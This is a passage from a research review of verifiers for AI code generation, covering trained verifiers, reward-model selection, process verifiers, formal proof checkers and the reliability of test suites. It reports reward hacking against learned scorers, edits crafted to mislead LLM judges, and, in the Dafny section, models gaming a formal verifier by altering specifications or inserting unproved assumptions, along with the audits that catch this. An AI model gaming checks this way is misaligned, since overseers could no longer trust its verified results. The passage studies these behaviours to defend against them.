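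MCTS-Judge relies on a general model, whereas Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, studied how to train a model for this job. Their verifier sees a contest problem and between two and five programs, exactly one of which is correct, and has to pick that one. They isolated three choices in the training recipe:

- whether the verifier writes a long reasoning trace before it answers;
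- whether training discourages wrong verdicts as well as encouraging right ones;
- whether the verifier learns from its own latest answers (on-policy training) or from a fixed set collected in advance.

The full training method, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, includes all three. The verifier writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it picks the correct program and 0 otherwise.

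The data came from 4,903 contest problems with about 25 synthetic tests each. The researchers kept only tests that agreed with known verdicts on human submissions more than 90% of the time. They used these tests to label programs that weak and strong language models wrote in Python, C++ and Java. The 50,000 training questions used programs by the weak models, and the wrong programs in them had failed at least half of the tests. No evaluation problem appeared in training.

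The table gives accuracy averaged over four evaluation sets. Lists of two, three, four and five items are equally common, so random guessing would score about 32%. The last column gives the cost of one training step.

| Recipe | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Cost per step, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% | $36.99 |
| Brief reasoning instead of long traces | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% | $9.46 |
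| Several updates per batch of answers | 39.0% | 55.5% | 75.3% | $31.14 |
| Fixed data collected in advance | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% | $7.09 |
| Learning from right verdicts only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% | $12.91 |

The smallest verifier scored below chance when trained on the fixed dataset. Before training, it gave a right answer only about 1% of the time, and the researchers note that learning from fixed data works poorly when the model would rarely produce the good answers itself. The larger models started higher and lost much less. Learning only from right verdicts lowered scores by 12 to 13 points at every size, and this form of training became unstable at 14B.

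Long traces had the largest effect at 14B, but most of the 26-point gap in the table came from having more room to reason rather than from reasoning style. The full recipe allowed up to 16,384 tokens, while the recipe with brief reasoning allowed 4,096. When both had 4,096, the long-trace model led by 2.4 points at 1.5B, 1.3 at 7B and 8.4 at 14B.

The next table breaks down the full recipe's results.

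| Evaluation set | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of programs as in training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Programs by stronger generators | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Programs edited to mislead the verifier | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

The third row is closest to how a search uses its verifier, since public tests have already removed the obvious failures. In that setting, the best verifier picked a wrong program a third of the time, even with at most five programs to choose from.

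The best case for cheaper training is in the same row. At 14B, the verifier trained on fixed data scored 67.6%, slightly above the full recipe, at about a fifth of the cost. At 7B, it scored 51.2%, against 53.1% for the full recipe, at less than half the cost. Venkatkrishna and colleagues therefore suggest fixed data for larger verifiers and on-policy training without long traces for small ones. Even with the savings, a small verifier may not be worth using, since the 1.5B verifier trained without long traces was only about three points better than guessing.

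Majority voting did not make up for weak training. A single answer from the verifier trained with the full recipe beat a vote over eight answers from the verifier trained only on correct verdicts.

These accuracies do not translate into Pass@1 because each question contained exactly one correct program, whereas a real pool may contain none or many. The researchers tested the verifiers only on contest problems and never used them to select among a generator's candidates. Verifiers for patches to whole repositories face further difficulties.

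### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change a program's outputs or test results, but it can change the score from a model that reads the code. Venkatkrishna and colleagues write that even the largest off-the-shelf models still struggle with such rewrites, citing two works from 2025, *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* by Haroon, Khan and colleagues and *SURGE* by Lyu, Huang and colleagues.

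The paper's misleading edits draw on known biases of language-model judges to make wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, these edits reduced the 14B verifier's accuracy from 73.2% to 58.1%. With 16,384 tokens, accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 83.7%, so longer reasoning made the verifier both more accurate and harder to fool. The experiment did not include scorers that output a single number, which have no reasoning step to lengthen.

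### Choosing the best of 64

Ma and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against scorers that don't run the code. Alongside their methods that do run it, they tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters, for selecting programs. The table gives Pass@1 for the same two generators and five benchmarks as their main comparison.

| Benchmark | 30B, random | 30B, best of 8 | 30B, best of 64 | 235B, random | 235B, best of 8 | 235B, best of 64 |
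|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 63.0% | 61.9% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 28.7% | 29.3% | 37.1% | 37.6% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 18.1% | 13.6% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

With eight candidates, the reward model scored an average of 0.4 points higher than a random pick. With 64, it scored lower than a random pick in seven of the ten comparisons and 1.3 points lower on average. The methods that ran code beat a random pick in all ten.

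Individual entries in the table are noisy. The 5.3-point loss on CodeForces amounts to three or four problems out of 64, and the best-of-64 figures come from one pool per problem, whereas the best-of-8 figures average over 100 random draws. But accuracy was lower with 64 candidates than with 8 in eight of the ten comparisons, as one would expect if the scorer overrates a few wrong programs.

Gui and colleagues measured the same decline at the top of the score range on MBPP+. Suppose a scorer's only error is to give its highest score to one kind of wrong program, which the generator writes one time in 30. A random pick would submit such a program at that same rate, but the search submits one whenever the pool contains one, which happens 24% of the time with eight candidates and 89% with 64.

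Agreement voting has the opposite weakness, because it rejects rare mistakes but not mistakes that most of the programs share. A system can combine the two methods, as OpenAI's o1-ioi did.

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a general model, and a scorer trained on code may do better. The AceCoder scorer consistently improved selection in its developers' tests, which used up to 16 candidates. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on LiveCodeBench with eight candidates, selection with a Skywork model reached 37.7%, while selection with tests from CURE, the model trained to write both programs and tests, reached 43.6%. None of the published comparisons covered here includes a code-specific scorer in the 64-candidate test on hard contest problems.

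### Training against the scorer

A scorer's flaws matter more in reinforcement learning than in selection, because the generator can learn to write programs that exploit them. AceCoder reports that using reward models this way could make the generator worse, and suggests that reward hacking may be the cause. Zhu and colleagues trained two generators on the DeepCoder problems, each with a different reward. The table gives their average accuracy on four benchmarks.

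| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Verified tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCoder's scorer | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

All three scorers improved the generators, but only CodeScaler improved them more than the tests did. Zhu and colleagues credit its cleaner training pairs, its syntax check and its graded scores, which can be higher for the better of two failed programs.

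CodeScaler learned from DeepCoder's verified tests, so it still depended on tests at an earlier stage. Zhu and colleagues also trained the 8B generator on 44,000 problems without running any tests and report a gain of 14.6 points over the untrained model. Training on the original 24,000 problems had already produced a gain of 13.6 points, so the extra problems added about one point.

*MARTI-MARS²* (2026) uses a scorer more cautiously. To catch pseudo-correct programs, it trains the scorer to predict whether a program will pass the hidden tests. The scorer doesn't affect the tree search. It only helps choose the final program, in combination with the public tests, so code that merely looks convincing cannot be chosen on its score alone. The scorer then has to choose among programs that are nearly right, which was also the hardest case for Venkatkrishna and colleagues' best verifiers.

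## Can a verifier guide the search before the program is finished?

Tests and execution-free scorers evaluate finished programs, but a tree search has to choose among unfinished ones. A process verifier scores unfinished programs or reasoning steps.

A natural score for an unfinished program is the probability that the generator will complete it correctly. Suppose a plan for the second-largest-value task so far contains only the step "sort the list". If 40% of the programs the generator writes from this plan remove the duplicates, the plan's true score is 0.4. There are too many possible programs to compute this score exactly, so each method estimates it.

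PG-TD and AdverMCTS score an unfinished program by completing it and running the result. A single completion gives a noisy estimate, since even with perfect tests the plan above would score 0 six times in ten. Averaging over more completions reduces the noise, but each one requires generating the rest of the program. Weak tests also distort the estimate, because programs that return the second-last item pass [3,1,2] too and push the plan's score towards 1.

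Researchers can do this work before the search by training a process verifier. They complete many plans, label each step with how well its completions did, and train a model to predict the label. Asking a general language model to rate each step takes the least preparation.

### Rewriting a bad thought

*RethinkMCTS* adds one thought, or step of reasoning, at each node, then writes a complete program and runs it on the public tests. The reward is the program's pass rate unless it passes every test, in which case the reward is 0.8 plus 0.2 times the model's own estimate that the code is correct. If that estimate runs from 0 to 1, a program that passes every test with an estimate of 0.5 earns 0.9, less than the 0.95 earned by a program that passes 19 tests out of 20.

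When a program fails a test, the system runs it block by block, records how the variables change, and asks the model which block is wrong. The model then uses this diagnosis to rewrite the newest thought. Suppose the thought is "sort the list and take the last item", and the program fails because it returns 3 on [3,1,2]. The model might change the thought to "take the second-last item". The new program passes, so the system stops repairing it.

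With GPT-4o mini and 16 rollouts, the method solved 94.5% of HumanEval, compared with 87.2% for one attempt and 93.3% for Tree of Thoughts, which also searches over thoughts but does not revise them using test results. Rewriting thoughts helped more than spending the same number of steps on extra rollouts. On introductory APPS problems, it raised the public-test success rate across all programs in the tree from 10.0% to 15.6%. Searching over thoughts also worked better than searching over tokens, lines or whole programs, at least with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

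The original experiments did not include best-of-16, but RethinkMCTS beat it on APPS in the later AdverMCTS comparison.

### CodePRM

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, first trained a process verifier using the method that works for mathematics. The verifier took the problem and the thoughts as input, and its training labels marked each thought as right or wrong. Choosing among finished candidates by its scores worked no better than choosing by random scores. The researchers explain that errors in a mathematical solution are easy to locate because a step often contains a partial result, while a thought about a program is usually an abstract plan, and a good plan can still lead to faulty code.

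They changed both the labels and the input:

1. A tree search wrote thoughts and programs for 600 APPS problems.
2. The system ran every program and labelled each thought with the average share of private tests passed by the programs that grew out of it. If three programs passed 100%, 80% and none of the tests, the label was 0.6.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a 7B model to predict these labels from the problem, the thoughts, the finished program and the result of running it on the public tests.

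Once trained, CodePRM therefore does not judge a plan before a program exists. The search still completes and runs a program for every plan, and CodePRM then identifies the faulty thought. If a program fails a public test, the generator rewrites the thoughts that score at or below a threshold such as 0.5. Programs that pass every public test are not revised, even if they are pseudo-correct.

The table gives Pass@1 with GPT-4o mini as the generator. Each column covers 100 problems, so one point is one problem.

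| Method | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| Best of 16, general process verifier (Skywork 7B) | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| Best of 16, CodePRM | 54 | 52 | 23 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 52 | 46 | 23 |
| RethinkMCTS | 59 | 49 | 28 |
| Tree search with CodePRM | 62 | 57 | 29 |

Tree search with CodePRM solved 12 more of the 300 problems than RethinkMCTS. That lead is not much larger than the noise, since *RethinkMCTS* reports 129 solved problems for Tree of Thoughts with the same generator and Li and colleagues report 121. But the lead held with a second generator, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and on problems from Codeforces.

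With the same verifier, the tree search solved 19 more problems than best-of-16. But it also rewrote thoughts, which best-of-16 apparently did not, so the gain may not come from the tree. CodePRM's large lead over the general process verifier may likewise come from reading the test results, which the general verifier does not do. The comparison also lacks a best-of-16 baseline that simply kept programs that passed the public tests.

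A model not trained as a verifier worked about as well as CodePRM on the easier problems. With the threshold rule, replacing CodePRM with GPT-4o mini changed the average share of private tests passed from 77.2% to 75.5% on introductory problems, from 76.3% to 77.6% on interview problems, and from 48.2% to 39.8% on competition problems.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, got a more favourable result for ordinary process verifiers. They drew eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and submitted the one with the highest score. One verifier was trained on mathematics and another on code.

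| Benchmark | One answer | Best of 8, mathematics verifier | Best of 8, code verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 81.1% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| MBPP+ | 72.2% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.2% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 49.0% | 54.2% | 52.3% |

These gains are hard to reconcile with scores that are no better than random. The two works use different generators, benchmarks and training data, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Both also used the verifier to choose among finished answers, so they provide little evidence of how well it would guide a search.

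*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) questions whether code needs trained process verifiers. In its experiments, running finished programs and having a language model reason about the results gave better guidance than scoring the program line by line. Line-level verifiers may be more useful in training. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) uses such a verifier to reward a generator for each correct line, because unit tests give no feedback until the program is complete.

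### Does guided search keep its lead as it grows?

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that guided search beats plain sampling when both produce few solutions and loses when both produce many. They tested 7B models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH. They used beam search, which is simpler than Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps b unfinished solutions, writes eight possible next steps for each, scores all the results, keeps the best b and permanently discards the rest. Plain sampling wrote b complete solutions independently. They measured sample coverage, counting a problem as solved if any of the b solutions was correct.

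The table shows how many percentage points more coverage guided search had than plain sampling on MATH, for DeepSeekMath 7B. One verifier predicted whether an unfinished solution would reach the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. "Unfamiliar" means that the training data contained no problems at that level.

| Problems | Predicts success, b = 1 | Predicts success, b = 32 | Judges steps, b = 1 | Judges steps, b = 32 |
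|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search wrote eight steps for every one it kept, so it lost despite using far more computation.

In 77% to 89% of the success-predicting verifier's failures, the search had written a step that could lead to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low to keep. Generating more candidates per step barely improved the verifier's chance of keeping a good one, and sometimes reduced it. If a good path survives each selection 95% of the time, it survives ten selections only about 60% of the time. Plain sampling avoids this loss because it never discards an unfinished solution.

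Coverage differs from Pass@1, though, and a higher share of correct answers in the pool could make it easier to choose one. Yu and colleagues argue that coverage is what matters in fields with a reliable final check, and they list code generation as one, but weak tests make it a doubtful example.

Two changes reduced the selection failures. The first picked survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores, and improved the selections by up to 11.8 points. The second completed each path once and had the same verifier score the finished solution. This worked best when the search ignored the score of the unfinished path.

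Chen and colleagues also tested search on mathematics and found that Monte Carlo tree search with a process verifier beat both beam search and best-of-N when computation was plentiful. Tree search can return to a branch it neglected, which may protect it from the permanent mistakes that hurt beam search. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chosen answer, not coverage, so the two results can both be right.

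There is less evidence on code. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) used HumanEval to test a search that keeps a population of unfinished programs, copying high-scoring ones and dropping low-scoring ones. Both this search and a best-of-N that ranked programs by the generator's own probability reached 73% Pass@1 and did not improve beyond 16 samples. Completing the unfinished programs before judging them raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, depending on the generator.

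*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) compared a tree search guided by a trained reward model with Reflexion, which writes down what went wrong and then retries. With Llama 3.1 8B, Reflexion did better below about 1,000 tokens but then levelled off, while the guided search kept improving.

Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, report that their tree search beat both repeated sampling and standard tree search on programming-contest problems with the same budget. Every node in their tree is a complete program, so tests can score it directly. They argue that standard tree search scales badly because it fixes the number of children per node, while a language model can keep producing new answers to the same prompt. Their algorithm decides at each node whether to write a new program or revise an existing one.

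None of these three experiments compares a trained process verifier with plain sampling at increasing sizes. The reversal Yu and colleagues found is therefore established for mathematics but only a plausible risk for code.

### How small errors compound

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, analyse why good verifiers can still guide badly. Let V be the exact probability that the generator will finish an output correctly. A search can then build the output step by step, choosing each next step with probability proportional to

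(generator's probability of the step) × V(output including that step)

The results follow the same distribution as the generator's correct outputs, and the search never has to write whole outputs and reject them.

A trained verifier only approximates V. In one of the paper's examples, a generator writes strings of a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The verifier is perfect except that it overrates every string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. At each step the search therefore picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half, which is 54.5% when ε = 0.2. A correct string of 400 letters normally contains 200 a's, give or take 10, but this search averages 218. Every string is still correct, but strings with many a's are overrepresented, and this distortion grows with ε times the square root of the length. In a program search, the same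 bias would concentrate the candidates on one kind of solution, which is harmful if those solutions share a mistake.

A verifier can also detect an error one step late. Its score for the current step then depends only on earlier steps, so it can't help choose among candidates for that step, and the search does no better than the generator alone. But the late score does show that the previous choice was bad, and a search that can backtrack could use it.

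Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the search move randomly up and down the tree. Their algorithm, VGB, gives each possible next step the weight above, using the approximate verifier V̂, and gives the move back to the parent the weight V̂(current output). Suppose the current output scores 0.6. If its possible continuations also average 0.6, the two directions have equal weight, so the search goes back half the time. If they average only 0.2, it goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

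They prove that the distribution of VGB's finished outputs can be made as close as desired to the ideal one, and that the error does not grow with length. The proof assumes that V̂ is within a constant factor of V for every unfinished output and that the search can score finished outputs exactly. If public tests provided the final score, the walk would converge on the generator's programs that pass those tests, including the pseudo-correct ones, so the precision ceiling would not rise.

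The factor by which a verifier's estimate is off matters more than the absolute error. On a hard task with a true value of 0.001, a verifier that gives 0.01 has an absolute error of only 0.009 but is off by a factor of ten. A bound on absolute error is provably not enough for any efficient algorithm. A second theorem requires the factor to be small only on average and does not require an exact final score, but it guarantees only that most good outputs do not become too rare.

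Backtracking also makes the search longer. For an output of H steps, the basic algorithm needs on the order of H³ moves and a refined version H², while a search that never backtracks needs H. At 100 steps, the refined version needs about 10,000 moves instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

The experiments are far from programming benchmarks. In the closest one, a 0.5B model wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB and the search without backtracking both produced only valid tests. VGB's mix of test lengths was closer to the ideal, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2 without backtracking, but the share of distinct tests was almost the same (37.4% and 37.0%). In a task of completing balanced brackets, VGB combined accuracy and variety better than the standard methods did.

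### Checkers that do not accept false proofs

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Coq, a proof assistant, the programmer writes a formal specification of what the program must guarantee, and the verifier accepts the program only if it can prove the guarantee for every input. For the second-largest-value task, the specification could require that the result is in the list, that some item is larger, and that all larger items are equal. The second-last-item program returns 5 on [5,5,3], where no item is larger than 5, so no proof exists.

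*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) uses such a verifier on unfinished programs. The generator adds Dafny lines or Coq commands until the verifier can check what it has so far. If the check fails, the search discards the addition. This never loses a program that could have succeeded, because no later line can fix the failure. If the check passes, the addition joins the search tree with a score of 1. That score can be too high, since the program may still be impossible to complete, and the search can waste time on it.

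They tested the method on 15 problems with a 34B model and a budget of 5,000 tokens. Its success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of sampling whole programs, which solved nothing in Coq. A tree search that finished each program before checking it came second. Yu and colleagues had found the opposite with learned verifiers, whose scores were more useful for finished solutions than for unfinished ones. A plausible reason is that a failed formal check is certain, whereas a learned verifier's low score is a guess.

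*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and AWS, 2026) uses the verifier to train the generator. A plain accept-or-reject signal gives the model little to learn from when nearly every attempt fails, so the training gives credit for partial proofs. The verifier breaks the specification into separate proof obligations, such as "this array access stays in bounds", and reports which ones failed. The training system counts the obligations before the attempt starts, so the model cannot raise its score by setting itself easier ones. The score is a weighted average of the share proved in each category. When the model writes both code and proof, guarantees about the result have weight 1 and array bounds have weight 0.5. If these are the only categories, an attempt that proves half of the result guarantees and all of the array bounds scores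 (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or 0.67.

The table shows success on held-out programs from DafnyBench, where the model receives only the specification.

| Training | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 88.7% |
| Partial credit, with a second model that repairs proofs | 93.5% |

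These percentages fit a held-out set of 62 programs, which would put the overall gain at 41 programs to 58.

The verifier does not accept false proofs, but a model can still get a wrong program verified by changing what has to be proved. For example, the second-last-item program becomes provably correct if the model adds the condition that no value appears twice in the list. The model can also weaken the guarantee or insert an assumption, which the verifier accepts without proof. Brandfonbrener and colleagues faced a version of this problem because their generator wrote its own specifications, so they gave each task a hidden check to confirm that the generator had proved the right property.

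Ma and colleagues audit every submission. One check compares the specification with the original and catches any change, and another looks for assumptions and skipped proofs. The penalties make cheating worse than failing:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

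The audit protects the specification from the model, but someone still has to write the specification. Half of the DafnyBench specifications are at least 16 lines long, and the median for SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on issues in real Python projects, is 117 lines. If the author of a specification overlooks the word "distinct" in the task and asks for the second-last item of the sorted list, the verifier will certify the program that returns 5 on [5,5,3], and the audit will not detect the mistake.

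## Are the reference test suites themselves reliable?

A test writer can overlook the word "distinct" as easily as a specification writer can. Researchers use hidden tests both to label the training data for scorers such as CodeScaler and to compute the Pass@1 figures for comparing verifiers, so an error in the tests affects both.

Whether a suite accepts wrong programs or rejects correct ones, it makes verifiers look more alike than they are. Suppose a method submits a correct program on a share x of tasks, and the suite accepts correct programs with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The measured Pass@1 is then

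τx + f(1 − x)

so a true gap between two methods shrinks by a factor of τ − f. With τ = 0.95 and f = 0.2, a ten-point gap shows up as 7.5 points. This assumes that the suite errs equally often on both methods' submissions, which may not hold, because a search that filters more strictly submits more convincing mistakes.

### Fifty programs per benchmark

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass in CodeContests are correct but too slow. Both figures match a small manual check in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which examined one accepted program for each of 50 problems per benchmark, chosen at random from those a one-billion-parameter model had solved.

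| Test suite | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that are wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before extension | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after extension | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 46% includes both wrong and slow programs, so the share that is correct but slow is 42%, or 21 programs out of 50. The samples are also small. For APPS, 30 wrong programs out of 50 is compatible with a true share between about 46% and 72%. The model was also weak and generated up to 10,000 programs per problem on APPS and up to a million on CodeContests, so many of the accepted programs were wrong ones that passed the tests by luck. A stronger generator would have fewer of these among its accepted programs.

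The last two rows show one of the earliest attempts to repair a suite. AlphaCode's researchers made new inputs by altering existing ones, for example by adding one to a number or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. These changes stopped most wrong programs from passing, but many slow ones still passed. The original tests came from Codeforces, which does not show tests longer than about 400 characters in full. Slow programs usually fail only on long inputs, which small changes to short inputs don't produce.

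EvalPlus made extended suites standard for short Python exercises a year later. It produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which Stroebl and colleagues, as well as Iyengar, used to count false positives of the original tests. It gives a language model the reference solution, asks for seed inputs, and derives many more from them. Stroebl and colleagues had to drop some MBPP tasks, which suggests that the larger suites are not perfect either.

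### Why 167 is the wrong answer

In one task, a program had to remove adjacent pairs of numbers until at most one number was left, scoring the difference within each pair, and return the highest possible total. Ma and colleagues found two accepted programs that returned different totals, 159 and 167, on [98,77,2,86,25,79,96], so at least one wrong program had passed the test suite.

Pairing off seven numbers always leaves one over. It stays in place throughout, so a number on its left can never become adjacent to one on its right. Each side must therefore pair off completely, which requires an even count, so only the first, third, fifth or seventh number can be left over.

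Within a side, the best total is the sum of the larger half minus the sum of the smaller half. You can always reach this total, because some number from the larger half is next to one from the smaller half, and removing that pair leaves the same problem with two fewer numbers.

| Leftover number | Best total on its left | Best total on its right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | 157 | 157 |
| 2 | 21 | 78 | 99 |
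| 25 | 105 | 17 | 122 |
| 96 | 159 | 0 | 159 |

The maximum is 159. One way to reach it is to remove 98 and 77 for 21 points, then 86 and 25 for 61, and finally 2 and 79 for 77.

The other program also tries keeping 86, the fourth number, which puts three numbers on each side. It then ignores the middle-sized number on each side and pairs the other two, scoring 98 − 2 = 96 on the left and 96 − 25 = 71 on the right, for a total of 167. But 98 and 2 are not adjacent, because 77 lies between them and has no number to pair with. The program's answer would leave three numbers in the list.

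The two programs compute the same total on lists of even length, so tests on those lists cannot distinguish them. On lists of odd length, the bug changes the result only when an illegal choice beats every legal one. Ma and colleagues say most of the benchmark's tests do too little to test the adjacency rule. Because the benchmark counts both programs as correct, a search that chooses the right one scores no higher.

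Ma and colleagues suggest using their verifier to add such inputs to existing suites. The verifier finds the disagreement, but someone still has to work out the answer as above, or run a trusted solution, to decide which output is right.

### How HardTestGen builds a suite

HardTestGen gets its expected outputs from trusted solutions. Programming contests are a good source because people have already submitted solutions that the contest sites accepted. He and colleagues collected 47,100 problems from 13 sites and kept the 32,500 that had at least one such solution and used plain text input and output. GPT-4o then wrote inputs of up to three kinds for each problem, out of four:

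- ten small inputs that imitate the examples in the task description;
- random inputs across the full allowed range, from a generator program that the system runs 20 times;
- for problems with a few possible answers, such as "yes" or "no", a separate generator for each answer, which replaces the random generator;
- "hacking" inputs, for which the model first describes several flawed solutions, then the situations in which they would fail, and then writes a generator for each situation.

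The model also writes a validator that checks whether each input obeys the task's rules. The system runs up to eight accepted human solutions on the valid inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared outputs become the expected outputs. For a quarter of the problems, exact comparison would be too strict, so the model writes a function that checks whether two outputs are equivalent.

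One contest problem shows what the hacking inputs add. The task is to find the longest walk to the right along a row of up to 100,000 squares, where each step must lead to a square that is no higher. One model-written program simulated the walk from every square, which gives correct answers but can take far too long. It finishes instantly on small inputs, and it is also quick on random heights because most walks end after a step or two. On 100,000 strictly decreasing heights, every walk runs to the end of the row, and the program needs about five billion steps.

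The pipeline produced suites for 26,600 problems, averaging 39 tests each, at about $0.23 per problem. It failed on the other 18% of problems. In 6.6% of cases all the supposedly accepted solutions were wrong, in 5.9% no outputs passed the agreement check, and in 3.7% the model produced no valid input.

### How much better are the new tests?

He et al. compared their HardTests suites with the existing ones for TACO and CodeContests. They used programs written by three models on 1,253 problems and by human contestants on another 800. They judged correctness by the official tests or the contest site's verdict. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and the second is recall, the share of correct programs that the suite accepts.

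| Programs written by | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Human contestants | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

HardTests' published gain of 11.22 percentage points in precision is the average of its eight gaps with the older suites, which range from −2.4 to 27.6 points. The negative gap is for human-written programs, on which TACO's tests were more precise but rejected almost a fifth of the correct programs. Some of these rejections occurred because TACO's tests compare output as exact text. For example, one task asked for a division accurate to three decimal places, and TACO's tests failed a correct program, apparently because its output had a different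 number of digits.

On the hardest problems, 17.8% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% for HardTests. HardTests accepted less than a fifth as many wrong programs on these problems, but a scorer trained on labels from either suite would still learn from many false positives where a search most needs help.

The results for the contest site Codeforces may exaggerate the gaps. The researchers submitted half of the programs to the site for problems where the three suites disagreed, but only 5% where the suites agreed, and the paper describes no correction for this. The advantage also holds on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, where the researchers had official tests for every program. Precision for the 7B model was 85.2% there, against 71.1% for TACO's tests.

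Precision depends heavily on the kinds of input. With only the ten small inputs, average precision for the 7B model was 42.4%. Adding the random or per-answer inputs raised it to 64.7%, and then adding the hacking inputs raised it to 79.2%, while recall dropped by less than a point in total. Without guidance, models are poor at writing inputs that catch slow programs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), the best of 15 models scored 52.2 on faults that give wrong answers but 21.2 on programs that exceed the time limit.

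### Do better tests train better models?

He et al. used HardTests in two kinds of training, both starting from Qwen3-4B. In rejection sampling, the model writes several solutions per problem, the researchers sort them by test results, and the model trains on a selection of them. This experiment used 4,989 problems for which Qwen3-4B had produced at least one accepted and one rejected program. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and two runs used the same roughly 5,000 problems with different tests. Pass@10 is the share of problems on which at least one of ten attempts is correct.

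| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning on accepted programs | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuning on randomly chosen programs | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on rejected programs | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The evaluation used 105 LiveCodeBench problems, so one percentage point is about one problem. Reinforcement learning with HardTests raised Pass@10 by nine problems but Pass@1 by only about one, so the better rewards barely helped a user who gets one attempt. He and colleagues conclude that TACO's tests hurt the model, but Pass@1 fell by only 1.5 points and Pass@10 rose by one problem.

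All three kinds of fine-tuning lowered Pass@1. Training on accepted programs lowered it least, so sorting the programs helped. But training on random programs lowered it more than training on rejected ones, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. The experiment did not include programs sorted by other tests, so it shows that a verifier is useful but not how much its quality matters.

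### Tests that reject correct repairs

Contest suites mostly err by accepting wrong solutions, whereas audits of repository benchmarks mostly found tests that reject correct ones. SWE-bench, the best-known of these benchmarks, takes its tasks from issues (problem reports) in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Its patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original fix and does not break the older ones. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified.

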